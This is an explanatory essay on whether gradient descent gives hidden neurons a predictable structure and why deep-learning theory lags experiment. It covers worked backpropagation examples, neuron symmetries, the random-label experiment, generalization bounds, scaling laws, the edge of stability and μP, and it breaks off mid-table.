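# Whether Gradient Descent Gives Hidden Neurons a Predictable Structure, and Why Theory Trails Experiment

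## What is a hidden neuron, and what would it mean for its training to be predictable?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one small part, the neuron. Such networks can recognise images, transcribe speech and write text without being programmed step by step. Engineers choose an arrangement of neurons and a set of examples, and an algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the network, sometimes billions of them, until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody decides what a particular neuron should respond to. The question here is whether neurons nevertheless develop in a regular way during training.

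### From a weighted sum to a network

A neuron takes in a list of numbers x and returns a single number a:

a = φ(w·x + b)

Here w holds one weight for each input, and w·x is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weight. Adding a constant, the bias b, gives the neuron's pre-activation, p = w·x + b. Applying the nonlinear function φ to p gives the neuron's activation, a. The function φ is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, p), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron is active on an example if its pre-activation is above zero, and inactive otherwise.

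Neurons are arranged in layers. Every neuron in a layer receives the same inputs, and the layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer. Without the nonlinear function, each output would be just a weighted sum of the network's inputs, however many layers there were. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, for example, used a small network that classifies handwritten digits in their experiments on single neurons. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, followed by two layers of 512 neurons each and ten output neurons, one for each digit. It has 1,024 neurons between input and output and about 670,000 adjustable numbers.

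Hidden neurons are the ones between a network's inputs and outputs. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which made the standard training method famous, defined them as units whose desired states the task does not specify. For example, the label on a training image specifies what the output neurons should do, but not what the 37th neuron of the first layer should do. That neuron's role is determined during training.

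### How training changes one neuron

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classification the usual loss on one example is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the network gave to the correct class, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random batch of examples, computes the average loss L over the batch, and changes every weight by the same rule:

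new w = old w − λ · ∂L/∂w

The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight w rises. The learning rate λ sets the size of the step. SGD then draws another batch and repeats, usually for many passes through the data. Backpropagation finds all these derivatives efficiently by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output back.

For the weights of one hidden neuron, the chain rule gives a sum over the N examples in the batch:

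∂L/∂w = (1/N) Σⱼ (∂Lⱼ/∂aⱼ) · φ′(pⱼ) · xⱼ

The factor ∂Lⱼ/∂aⱼ is the derivative of the loss on example j with respect to the neuron's activation. If it is negative, more activation on that example would lower the loss. The factor φ′(pⱼ) is the slope of the nonlinear function at the neuron's pre-activation, and xⱼ is the neuron's input. *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, a chapter of the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, calls the product of the first two factors the neuron's "error" and multiplies it by the activation coming in along each weight.

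Under the formula, each update adds some of the inputs to the neuron's weights and subtracts others, depending on the sign of ∂Lⱼ/∂aⱼ. That derivative is the only complicated part. To compute it, backpropagation multiplies the error of each neuron in the next layer by the weight that connects it to the hidden neuron, then adds up the products. Those weights and errors also change at every step. So for each example, a hidden neuron gets one number from the rest of the network, and that number depends on everything downstream.

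With ReLU, the slope φ′ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. An example that leaves the neuron inactive therefore contributes nothing to the change in its weights, a point Carbonnelle (2022) emphasizes in *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior*. A neuron that is inactive on every example in a batch gets no update from that batch.

### One update by hand

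Suppose a network has two inputs, one hidden ReLU neuron and one output neuron. The output neuron applies the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number z into a probability. The hidden neuron starts with weights w = (0.5, 0.3) and bias b = −0.1, and the output neuron starts with weight v = 2 and bias c = −1. The batch is a single example, x = (1, 2), whose correct answer is 1.

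In the forward pass, the pre-activation is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.0, which is positive, so the activation is also 1.0. The output neuron computes z = 2 × 1.0 − 1 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.731. The loss is −ln(0.731) = 0.313.

Going backward, the derivative of this loss with respect to z is the output minus the correct answer, 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Since z rises by 2 for each unit of hidden activation, ∂L/∂a is 2 × (−0.269) = −0.538. The ReLU slope is 1. The gradient for the hidden weights is then −0.538 times the input (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the update looks like this:

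| Parameter | Before | Derivative of the loss | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 0.500 | −0.538 | 0.554 |
| w₂ | 0.300 | −1.076 | 0.408 |
| b | −0.100 | −0.538 | −0.046 |
| v | 2.000 | −0.269 | 2.027 |
| c | −1.000 | −0.269 | −0.973 |

On the same example, the hidden neuron's activation is now 1.32, the output has risen from 0.731 to 0.847, and the loss has fallen from 0.313 to 0.167.

Suppose the original network receives a different example, x = (−1, −1), again with correct answer 1. The pre-activation is −0.9, so the hidden neuron outputs 0. The network's output is σ(−1) = 0.269 and the loss is 1.313, about four times as large as before. The derivative with respect to the activation is −1.462, so more activation would reduce the loss considerably. But the ReLU slope is 0, so w and b do not change, and v does not change because the activation it multiplies is 0. Only the output bias c changes.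 The update in the table, which was computed from the previous example, lowers this example's pre-activation from −0.9 to −1.01, so the neuron ends up further from activating on an example where activation would reduce the loss.

### A rule without roles

The table lists its five parameters in one column, and SGD applies the same update rule to each. Grouping the derivatives by neuron, as the formula above does, doesn't change the result, and no term in the rule assigns a role to a neuron. *Experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging from backpropagation* (Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2019) describes gradient descent as working on an "unstructured collection of parameters", all adjusted to reduce one global loss.

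Trained hidden neurons often look as if they have specific roles. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a small network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input, so nothing in the input marked anyone as Italian or as a grandparent. The 24 inputs for people fed into six hidden neurons. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, one of these neurons mainly separated English from Italian people, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The network also answered the four remaining facts correctly. The researchers found these roles by looking at the weights, which they had shrunk slightly at each training step to make them easier to interpret. This may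 have made the roles clearer than they would otherwise have been.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger network, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters. Its hidden neurons are somewhat more elaborate than the formula above, since each multiplies two weighted sums together, but each still has a single activation. The researchers gave the model 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and looked for neurons that contributed to the answers. An automatically generated description linked one neuron in layer 23 to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. Rescaling this neuron's activation alone changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the questions. This effect on the output is stronger evidence than the description,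 but it comes from only one neuron, which the researchers picked because it scored highest in its group.

### Why a neuron's number means nothing

In the model's files, that neuron is number 8079 of its layer, but the number is arbitrary. If neurons 5 and 9 of a hidden layer swap places, each keeping its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order and gets the same total. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey of such transformations, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) trace this observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen. The observation holds for any nonlinear function, provided all neurons in the layer use the same one. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026), and the network computes the same function in every one.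 For a layer of 512 neurons, d! has 1,167 digits.

If two neurons trade their starting weights and the data arrive in the same order, they also trade their final weights. In ordinary practice, the starting weights of all neurons in a layer are drawn independently from one distribution, so before the draw every position is equally likely to end up with any given role. A neuron's starting weights might therefore help predict its role, but its position does not, except in networks deliberately built to prevent such swaps. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) covers several of these designs, including one that removes a different set of incoming connections for each neuron, so that no two are interchangeable.

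Two neurons in a layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical gradients. Unless some other source of randomness separates them, they stay identical throughout training, so any differences between neurons must grow out of random differences in their initial weights. Rumelhart and colleagues started from small random weights for this reason, "to break symmetry".

In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2 and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the network's function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out this symmetry in general form. In the worked example, the rescaled values are w = (1.0, 0.6), b = −0.2 and v = 1, and the output is still 0.731. Rescaling does affect training, however, so two networks that compute the same function can learn differently.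 The gradient on w is now half as large while w is twice as large, so one step changes the hidden weights by a quarter as much relative to their size.

### Three senses of "predictable"

People who call a hidden neuron's training predictable may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

*Consistency within one run* means that a neuron keeps developing in the same direction while the network trains. One test is whether, for a given example, the derivative ∂L/∂a keeps the same sign from the first batch to the last or switches back and forth as the rest of the network changes. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer recorded these signs in their digit classifier and found them steady for most examples.

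*Recurrence across runs* means that retraining the network from a different seed, the random number that fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the data, produces similar neurons. Since a neuron's position means nothing, the comparison has to use behaviour, for instance whether two neurons are active on the same inputs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work that found such similar neurons in separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2. Consistency does not guarantee recurrence, because a neuron could favour the same few hundred images throughout one run and have no counterpart in the next.

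*Derivation in advance* is the most demanding of the three. It means using the data, the architecture and the starting weights to work out, before training, what a neuron will learn to do. This is always possible in a trivial sense, because running the same program from the same seed, on hardware that rounds numbers identically, produces the same neuron. A useful derivation would take less work than training, or at least explain why training produces that result rather than another.

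Some evidence suggests that the training of individual neurons will be hard to predict. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of identical networks on identical batches, with all other randomness switched off, and slightly altered one network in each pair. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different solutions. The same small change had much less effect later on. In *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, Ly and Gong (2025) asked how much it would help to know the starting weights more exactly. Their simplest network had two hidden neurons, which training mostly drove to become either identical or mirror images of each other. Halving the chance that two nearly equal starts would end differently required shrinking the gap between them by a factor of several thousand.

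That small network used an unusually high learning rate, at which training is chaotic, so the figure does not directly apply to ordinary practice. Ly and Gong did find that extra precision in the starting weights also barely helped in about 500,000 larger networks. In their main example, however, they counted outcomes as different if different neurons in the last hidden layer had fallen to zero, and some of those outcomes may differ only in how the neurons are numbered. They therefore also compared what the networks computed, which does not depend on the numbering, and extra precision barely helped there either.

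A theory might still derive which kinds of neuron a network will contain, and roughly how many of each, without following any single neuron from its starting weights to its final role, just as we can expect storms in Ireland every winter without knowing in June which day in January one will arrive. No theory can yet derive even these kinds and rough counts for networks of practical size.

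## Why does the theory of deep networks still trail experiment?

Engineers have trained neural networks by stochastic gradient descent since the 1980s, but nobody yet has a full theory of what this training produces. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer wrote in *Discovering the mechanics of hidden neurons* (2018) that after more than thirty years such networks "still escape our understanding", so they put theory aside for a while and experimented on single neurons. There is good evidence that we don't yet understand trained networks, but much less that they are too intricate for any theory, as some sceptics hold.

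### The alchemy dispute

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Ali Rahimi, who compared the field's current practice to alchemy in a "test of time" award talk at the machine-learning conference NIPS in December 2017. A week later, in *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) explained that they had meant the word as a name for a way of working that gets practical results, not as an insult. They thought too many researchers tried things until a benchmark score went up. They mainly wanted controlled experiments of the kind a physicist runs on a complicated system, and only secondarily more mathematics.

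One of their examples was batch normalization, a step in many networks that rescales each neuron's pre-activations to have mean zero and variance one over each batch. It makes training faster and more stable, and Rahimi and Recht admired it but admitted they did not understand it. The popular explanation was that it keeps the distribution of each layer's inputs steady while earlier layers change. Batch normalization was already a standard component when Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues showed, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, that this steadiness has little to do with its success.

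Rahimi and Recht also argued that gradient descent gets too much credit. Engineers adjust a network's design until gradient descent can train it, so the designs in use are those that suit the algorithm. As a result, an optimizer that lowers the training error faster can do worse on test examples. If this is right, a theory of gradient descent alone would not explain why networks work, because their success also depends on years of trial and error in design.

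In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun called Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy insulting and wrong. He pointed out that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also saw a danger in demanding theory first. Because neural networks had no guarantee that training would converge, the field dropped them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs, even though the networks already worked.

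The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both accepted that understanding was missing, and Rahimi and Recht had not asked anyone to wait for theorems. But LeCun's history weakens the thirty-years argument. If most of the field ignored neural networks for over ten of those years, theorists have had much less than thirty years to study them.

The complaint continued after the dispute ended. Carbonnelle repeated the word "alchemy" in 2022, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still call our understanding "primitive". They write that engineers find training methods largely by trial and error, that theory plays little part in daily practice, and that the mysteries may be deeper now than ten or twenty years ago. They nevertheless expect a theory to come, and titled their paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

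### What classical theory predicts

Statistical learning theory, which is mainly about generalization, is the theory that failed most visibly. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain its reasoning to philosophers in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. A classifier has a training error, the fraction of the n training examples it gets wrong, and a true error, the probability that it gets a fresh example wrong. If someone picks a classifier before looking at the data, its training error estimates its true error the way a poll estimates public opinion, and with enough examples the two will be close.

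Training, however, picks the classifier after looking at the data, from a large class of candidates, and some candidates will fit the sample by luck. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every candidate at once, and it gets weaker as the class gets larger. For a class of M classifiers, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of them satisfy

true error ≤ training error + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For infinite classes, a measure of capacity replaces ln M. The usual measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A guarantee that holds for any data source exists only if the capacity is finite, and a smaller capacity gives a stronger guarantee. This is the reason for the old advice to keep models simple or regularize them, usually by adding a penalty for complexity.

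The formula gives no useful bound for a neural network. A network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons that takes in small colour images has about 1.2 million weights. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, ln M is about 27 million. With 50,000 training images, the formula then guarantees only that the true error is at most the training error plus 16, and no error can exceed 1. A defender of the theory can answer that gradient descent reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible networks, so the number that matters is far smaller than M.

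### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, put this defence to the test. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. A photograph of a frog might now count as a truck, and it kept that label throughout training. Nothing in such labels carries over to new images, so test accuracy can only be about 10%. The researchers then trained several networks without changing any settings. With regularization off, they measured these accuracies, in percent:

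| Network | Weights | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

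Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks also fitted images whose pixels the researchers had shuffled or replaced with noise. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels without new tuning reached 95.2% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on test images.

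These results rule out the defence that gradient descent can reach only a small class of networks. If that were true, the training error would be close to the true error on any data, including data with random labels. But with random labels, the true error is about 90% and the training error was close to zero.

Other classical measures fail for a related reason. Rademacher complexity measures how well, on average, the best function in a class can match random labels of +1 and −1. A class that can fit any labels scores 1, the maximum, which makes the resulting bound trivial. Uniform stability measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome of training, but it does not depend on the labels. Each of these measures has the same value for true and random labels, so it cannot explain why the small Inception network's gap between training and test accuracy is 14 points with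 true labels and 90 with random ones.

Regularization doesn't explain generalization either. Zhang and colleagues tried weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and random cropping of the images. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on test images with both on and 85.75% with both off. On ImageNet, turning off all regularization lowered test accuracy much more, from 77.84% to 59.80%. Regularization clearly helps, but most of the generalization remained without it, even on ImageNet, where guessing would score 0.1%.

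A short proof in the same paper shows that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can memorize any labels on n inputs of dimension d. In the construction, all hidden neurons share the same incoming weights, which place the n inputs in order along a line. Each neuron has a different bias, so that moving along the line activates one more neuron before each example. The outgoing weights can then correct the output one example at a time. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, this takes about 102,000 weights, less than a tenth as many as the smallest network in the table has. The hidden neurons in such a network would reflect only the order of the images along an arbitrary line. The architecture alone therefore does not force hidden neurons to respond to anything meaningful, and if they do, the cause must lie in the training and the data.

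As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, none of this contradicts statistical learning theory. Its guarantees hold for every possible source of data, and a network without such a guarantee may still do well on the data people care about. The theorems' conditions do not hold in these cases, so the theorems cannot explain the result.

### Is generalization still a mystery?

Not according to Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. On this view, the random-label result is a problem only for theories that measure the size of the whole class, and a different kind of bound, also decades old, handles it well. Give every candidate h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

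true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If all M candidates have equal weight, the bound reduces to the earlier formula. But the weights can favour candidates that fit into a short computer file. For a trained network that compresses to C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then roughly 0.69 × C. The class can be any size, because the bound depends on the compressed size of the trained network rather than the number of candidates.

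A rough calculation shows why this bound, unlike the older ones, separates true labels from random ones. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them all cannot compress below that size. The formula then gives an error limit above 1, which correctly guarantees nothing. For true labels, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights, at 95% confidence. Under the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would have to compress to about 4,000 bits to get a guarantee that strong.

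Wilson also reproduces the puzzling behaviour without neural networks. A polynomial of degree 150 can fit pure noise. With a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x, it also fits simple data with a simple curve, because it uses high powers only where the data require them. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels perfectly and still generalizes reasonably well, as the networks did.

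Even gradient descent may not be essential for good generalization. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss, and such networks generalized about as well as trained ones. This procedure is far too slow for practical use, which limits the size of the networks anyone can test. But if the finding holds more widely, we can learn little about what gradient descent does to hidden neurons from good generalization alone.

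Sterkenburg and colleagues object to this type of explanation, in which training favours "simple" solutions and simple solutions generalize. How simple a single classifier is depends on the language used to describe it, and they know of no theorem that connects any such notion of simplicity to generalization. The bound that Wilson uses is a theorem, but it does not quite answer this objection, because it holds for any weights fixed in advance, including weights that favour long files over short ones. The bound is tighter for classifiers given a high weight beforehand, and simplicity is only one way of assigning weights. The high compressibility of networks trained on photographs is a separate, empirical fact.

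Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the norm of a solution, a common measure of its simplicity, fails to predict test error. They fitted a linear method exactly to the handwritten digits of MNIST, choosing the solution with the smallest norm. Its norm was about 220 and its test error was 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with wavelets, the norm rose to 390, but the test error fell to 0.6%.

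Wilson makes a strong case that good generalization from a network that can memorize noise is no longer a paradox. But the bound is computed after training, so it applies only to the finished network and doesn't predict what training will produce. The polynomial also lacks representation learning, which matters most here. Its terms x, x², x³ and so on are fixed, and training changes only their coefficients. In a neural network the corresponding terms are the activations of hidden neurons, and training changes those too. Wilson lists representation learning among the features that distinguish neural networks, and says it is not entirely clear why they are so efficient at it.

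### What blocks a derivation

In linear models, theorists can work out in advance what gradient descent will find. If a model predicts w·x and has more weights than training examples, infinitely many choices of w can fit the labels perfectly. Zhang and colleagues show that SGD started from w = 0 reaches the one with the smallest norm when the training inputs are linearly independent. Each update adds a multiple of a training input to w, so w is always a weighted sum of those inputs, and only one such sum fits all the labels. The order of the batches doesn't change the result. This argument fails for models with hidden neurons, for several reasons.

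The loss of the linear model is convex, meaning the loss halfway between two settings of the weights is never above the average of the losses at those settings. Any point where the gradient vanishes is then a global minimum, so a theorist can describe where training ends without following the path it takes. Hidden neurons make the loss non-convex. If two neurons with different roles trade places in a copy of a trained network, the copy has the same low loss as the original. Halfway between the two networks, those neurons have identical weights, so the network has in effect lost a neuron, and its loss will usually be higher.

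Nonconvexity does not hinder training much, since gradient descent often drives the training loss to nearly zero in practice, but it makes the trained network harder to derive because the result depends on where training starts and the path it takes. Wilson describes a further complication called mode connectivity, in which curves of nearly zero training loss connect separately trained networks. Networks at different points on such a curve make different predictions on test examples, so a low training loss does not determine which function a network has learned.

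Coupling between layers makes training hard to analyze even in the smallest case. A network with one input x, one hidden neuron with no nonlinear function, and one output computes v·w·x, where w and v are its weights. If e is the output minus the correct answer and the loss is e²/2, the derivative with respect to w is e·v·x and the derivative with respect to v is e·w·x. Each weight's rate of change depends on the other's current value, so the two equations have to be solved together. The linear argument also fails, because each update to v adds a multiple of w·x, which changes as w changes. Real networks have many layers and a nonlinear function at each neuron. Theorists can solve certain simplified networks exactly, but usually only for special starting weights and data.

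The number of dimensions is another obstacle. Mathematicians often study a surface near a point using the matrix of its second derivatives, called the Hessian. The digit classifier in the previous section has about 670,000 weights, so the Hessian has about 450 billion entries. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of weights. Simon and colleagues consider a theory that follows the individual weights of such networks "all but hopeless".

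The outcome also depends on hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size, the scale of the starting weights and the width of the layers. Some change the kind of training. For example, multiplying a network's output by a large constant can make training lazy, so that hidden neurons barely change, while a small constant can make it rich. A theorem that holds at one setting may be false at another. If Rahimi and Recht are right about how engineers arrive at their designs, the combinations of settings in use are an unusual selection, and a theorem about networks in general may miss what makes those combinations work.

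The last obstacle is natural data. In the random-label experiment, test accuracy fell from 86% to 10% even though the architecture, algorithm, hyperparameters and photographs stayed the same. Any derivation of test accuracy must therefore describe how labels relate to images, and nobody has such a description. Simon and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by inviting the reader to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values. Theorists often work with artificial data instead, such as Gaussian noise with a simple rule for the labels. They know some regularities of natural data: word frequencies follow a power law, and images have similar structure at many scales. But they are still far from predicting what a particular neuron will respond to from these facts.

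Natural data seem to be the hardest of these obstacles. The others make calculations difficult, but researchers know the starting equations.

### A gas is intricate too

According to Simon and colleagues, the main difficulty for theory is that training is complex, not that it is opaque. Physicists had to infer the laws of motion from observation, but engineers wrote the update rule that governs a neural network's training. Researchers can also record every weight, activation and gradient at every step, and repeat a run with a single change.

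A complex system can still have a predictive theory. Nobody can follow the collisions of the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air, but the air's pressure, volume and temperature obey PV = nRT. Physicists derive this law by letting the number of particles go to infinity, and it holds well for real amounts of gas. Similarly, calculating a turbulent flow is extremely hard, but engineers can predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent from a single number, computed from the pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity.

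The gas law works because the differences between molecules average out. Hidden neurons become different from one another during training, and the network depends on those differences, so averages may not capture what matters. The comparison with gases therefore shows only that simple laws are possible. Researchers have to look for such laws in neural networks themselves, and they have found several.

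### Scaling laws

The most widely used of these laws is that, within a family of architectures, the test loss falls as a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data or the amount of computation. For a network of size N, the loss is proportional to N^(−α) for some constant α. If α were 0.1, every tenfold increase in size would multiply the loss by 0.79, whether the network started with a million weights or a billion. Engineers can fit the curve to small networks and use it to decide how to allocate computation for a large one.

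Researchers have to measure α because no theory can reliably predict it for realistic networks and data. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the power law, including the number of dimensions in which the data effectively vary and power laws within the tasks themselves. The exponent may also depend on the architecture and the optimizer. They write that they "still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. As a demanding test of any explanation, they propose deriving the exponents before anyone trains the networks.

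### The edge of stability

Theory has made more progress on a regularity in the curvature of the loss. Sharpness is the curvature in the most curved direction, given by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. When researchers train a typical network by full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, the sharpness rises and then settles near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. This happens in different architectures and at different learning rates.

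The number 2/η comes from applying gradient descent with step size η to a quadratic loss. Along one direction, let the loss be hx²/2, where h is the curvature and x is the distance from the minimum. The gradient is hx, so each step changes x to (1 − ηh)x. The distance shrinks if h is below 2/η and grows if h is above it. If η = 0.1, the limit is 20. At a curvature of 18, each step multiplies x by −0.8, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. At 22, each step multiplies x by −1.2, so the weight overshoots and ends up farther away each time.

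Training would then diverge on a purely quadratic loss, but in a real network it usually does not, and theorists can now explain why. As the oscillations across a steep valley grow, the third derivatives of the loss push the weights along the valley to where it is less steep. The sharpness drops and the oscillations die down, and then the sharpness can rise again. Simon and colleagues describe work from 2025 that models the whole course of full-batch training as smooth descent with a penalty on curvature. Its predictions closely match the measured paths of the weights in realistic networks.

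Theorists understand less well why the sharpness rises. They can prove that it rises in networks without nonlinear functions, but they have no quantitative explanation for ordinary networks. Most networks also train on small random batches, often with more elaborate optimizers, and the theory does not yet fully cover those. No one knows how the limit on sharpness affects the features that hidden neurons learn.

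### Learning rates that transfer across widths

The best learning rate normally changes as a network gets wider, and finding it by trial and error on a large network takes a lot of computation. Theorists therefore wrote the learning rate as η₀ × width^c and asked which exponents c, together with similar ones for the starting weights, give sensible training as the width goes to infinity. They found that whenever training neither diverges nor leaves the network's output unchanged, the hidden neurons either stay at their starting state or learn. Engineers want them to learn, and this requirement fixes the exponents. The resulting recipe is called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP.

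Simon and colleagues reproduce a test on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Under the standard recipe, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Under μP it stayed nearly constant, so engineers could save money by tuning a narrow network and copying the setting to a wide one. A calculation about hidden neurons at infinite width led to the prediction that this would work, which is probably the best single argument against the view that theory has nothing to offer.

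The derivation is incomplete because it applies to infinite width, while real networks have widths far smaller than the number of examples they train on. The usefulness of transferring a learning rate from a narrow network to a wider one depends on how quickly the best rate converges as width grows, which the original theory does not determine. Later studies found that a few statistics of the network converge quickly and approximately determine the best settings, but this evidence does not yet amount to a full explanation.

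### What the sceptics say

Simon and colleagues also answer the common arguments against a theory of deep learning. One is a more general form of the thirty-years argument, that capable people have tried for decades and would have found a theory if one existed. They reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that researchers have only lately had large networks to measure, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. The point about measurement is the most persuasive, since some of the phenomena that theorists now try to explain became visible only in large networks. The comparison with other sciences shows only that thirty years without a theory does not prove failure.

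Another objection is that theorists understand only toy systems, which are far from large language models. Simon and colleagues concede that building up to language models will take considerable time. They answer that a theory of one part can be useful before a theory of the whole exists, and μP is an example.

The paper argues that the field needs a theory of both data and networks, while some critics say it needs only a theory of data. The critics' best evidence is the random-label experiment, in which changing only the labels removed all generalization. But the network matters too, since on the same photographs with the same true labels, the small Inception network scored 86% and the network with one hidden layer scored 51%.

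A newer argument is that AI systems will work out the theory before people do, so people need not bother. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will more likely come from human scientists working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand. The forecast about breakthroughs has the least support. The paper offers no evidence for it, and none of the obstacles above requires a human to overcome it. An AI system can also run the experiments, since they take place entirely on computers. However, a proof needs a precise statement to prove, and parts of the field do not have one. For example, researchers still have no agreed formal definition of the "features" that networks learn. People will need a theory they can understand regardless of who finds it first.

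Finally, some people care about what a model does as a whole and think a theory of its small parts is too detailed to help. Simon and colleagues answer by comparing the study of neural networks to physics, biology and psychology, which all describe living things usefully at different levels. Their own theory would correspond to physics. Yet the three regularities above concern the test loss, the sharpness and the best learning rate, each of which is a single number for an entire network and doesn't show the role of any particular neuron. A summary of Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer's research, *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training*, calls the decision to study single neurons a bet, because the training algorithm works on the whole network at once.

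## Why experiment on single neurons when gradient descent takes no notice of them?

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer raise the main objection themselves. *An experimental study of the neuron-level mechanisms emerging during backpropagation-based training* calls splitting a network into neurons "a priori senseless" because gradient descent ignores that division. Unlike backpropagation, other learning rules describe what happens at each neuron. In Hebbian learning, for example, a weight grows when the two neurons it connects are active at the same time.

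Their case for studying neurons anyway runs roughly like this:

1. However large a deep network is, it consists of copies of one simple part.
2. Researchers can record everything that happens to that part during training.
3. If the copies behave in a regular way that nobody programmed, researchers can study this behaviour one neuron at a time, and theorists get something definite to explain.

It is therefore worth looking for such behaviour, but this remains a bet, because nothing guarantees that the behaviour exists.

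A network consists of copies of one part, but that alone is little reason to study the part. A novel consists of copies of 26 letters, yet studying one letter would not reveal the plot. Weights are also copies of one part, and they are simpler than neurons. To justify studying neurons, we need some reason to expect regular behaviour in them rather than in weights or whole layers.

A stronger reason to experiment on single neurons is that they are easy to record. Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of brain cells, as *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) points out, but anyone with an artificial network can record every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like. For each neuron they studied, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer recorded the derivative ∂L/∂a for 30,000 images at 2,350 moments during training, or about 70 million values. They also recorded the neuron's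 pre-activations, which show whether its response to its inputs actually changes in the direction that would lower the loss.

If single neurons behave regularly, theorists could divide a large problem into smaller ones. It is hard to explain why networks generalize, partly because so many things affect test accuracy. Theorists could instead ask why the derivative that reaches a particular neuron keeps the same sign for most images. That question concerns a single quantity, for which the chain rule gives an exact formula. However, the derivative depends on everything downstream of the neuron, so this approach works only if the neuron's behaviour stays simple despite that dependence.

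### The directions that ReLU singles out

The best technical reason for choosing neurons comes from the nonlinear function φ. A layer of 512 neurons outputs 512 activations, which form a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. One could also measure along other axes, such as 0.6 times neuron 5 minus 0.8 times neuron 9.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with pre-activations p₁ and p₂, and an output neuron with weights (3, 1) and no bias. Rotating the layer gives two new neurons with pre-activations 0.6p₁ − 0.8p₂ and 0.8p₁ + 0.6p₂. Both are still weighted sums of the layer's inputs, so a neuron can compute either one. The same rotation changes the output neuron's weights to (1, 3).

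| | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
|---|---|---|
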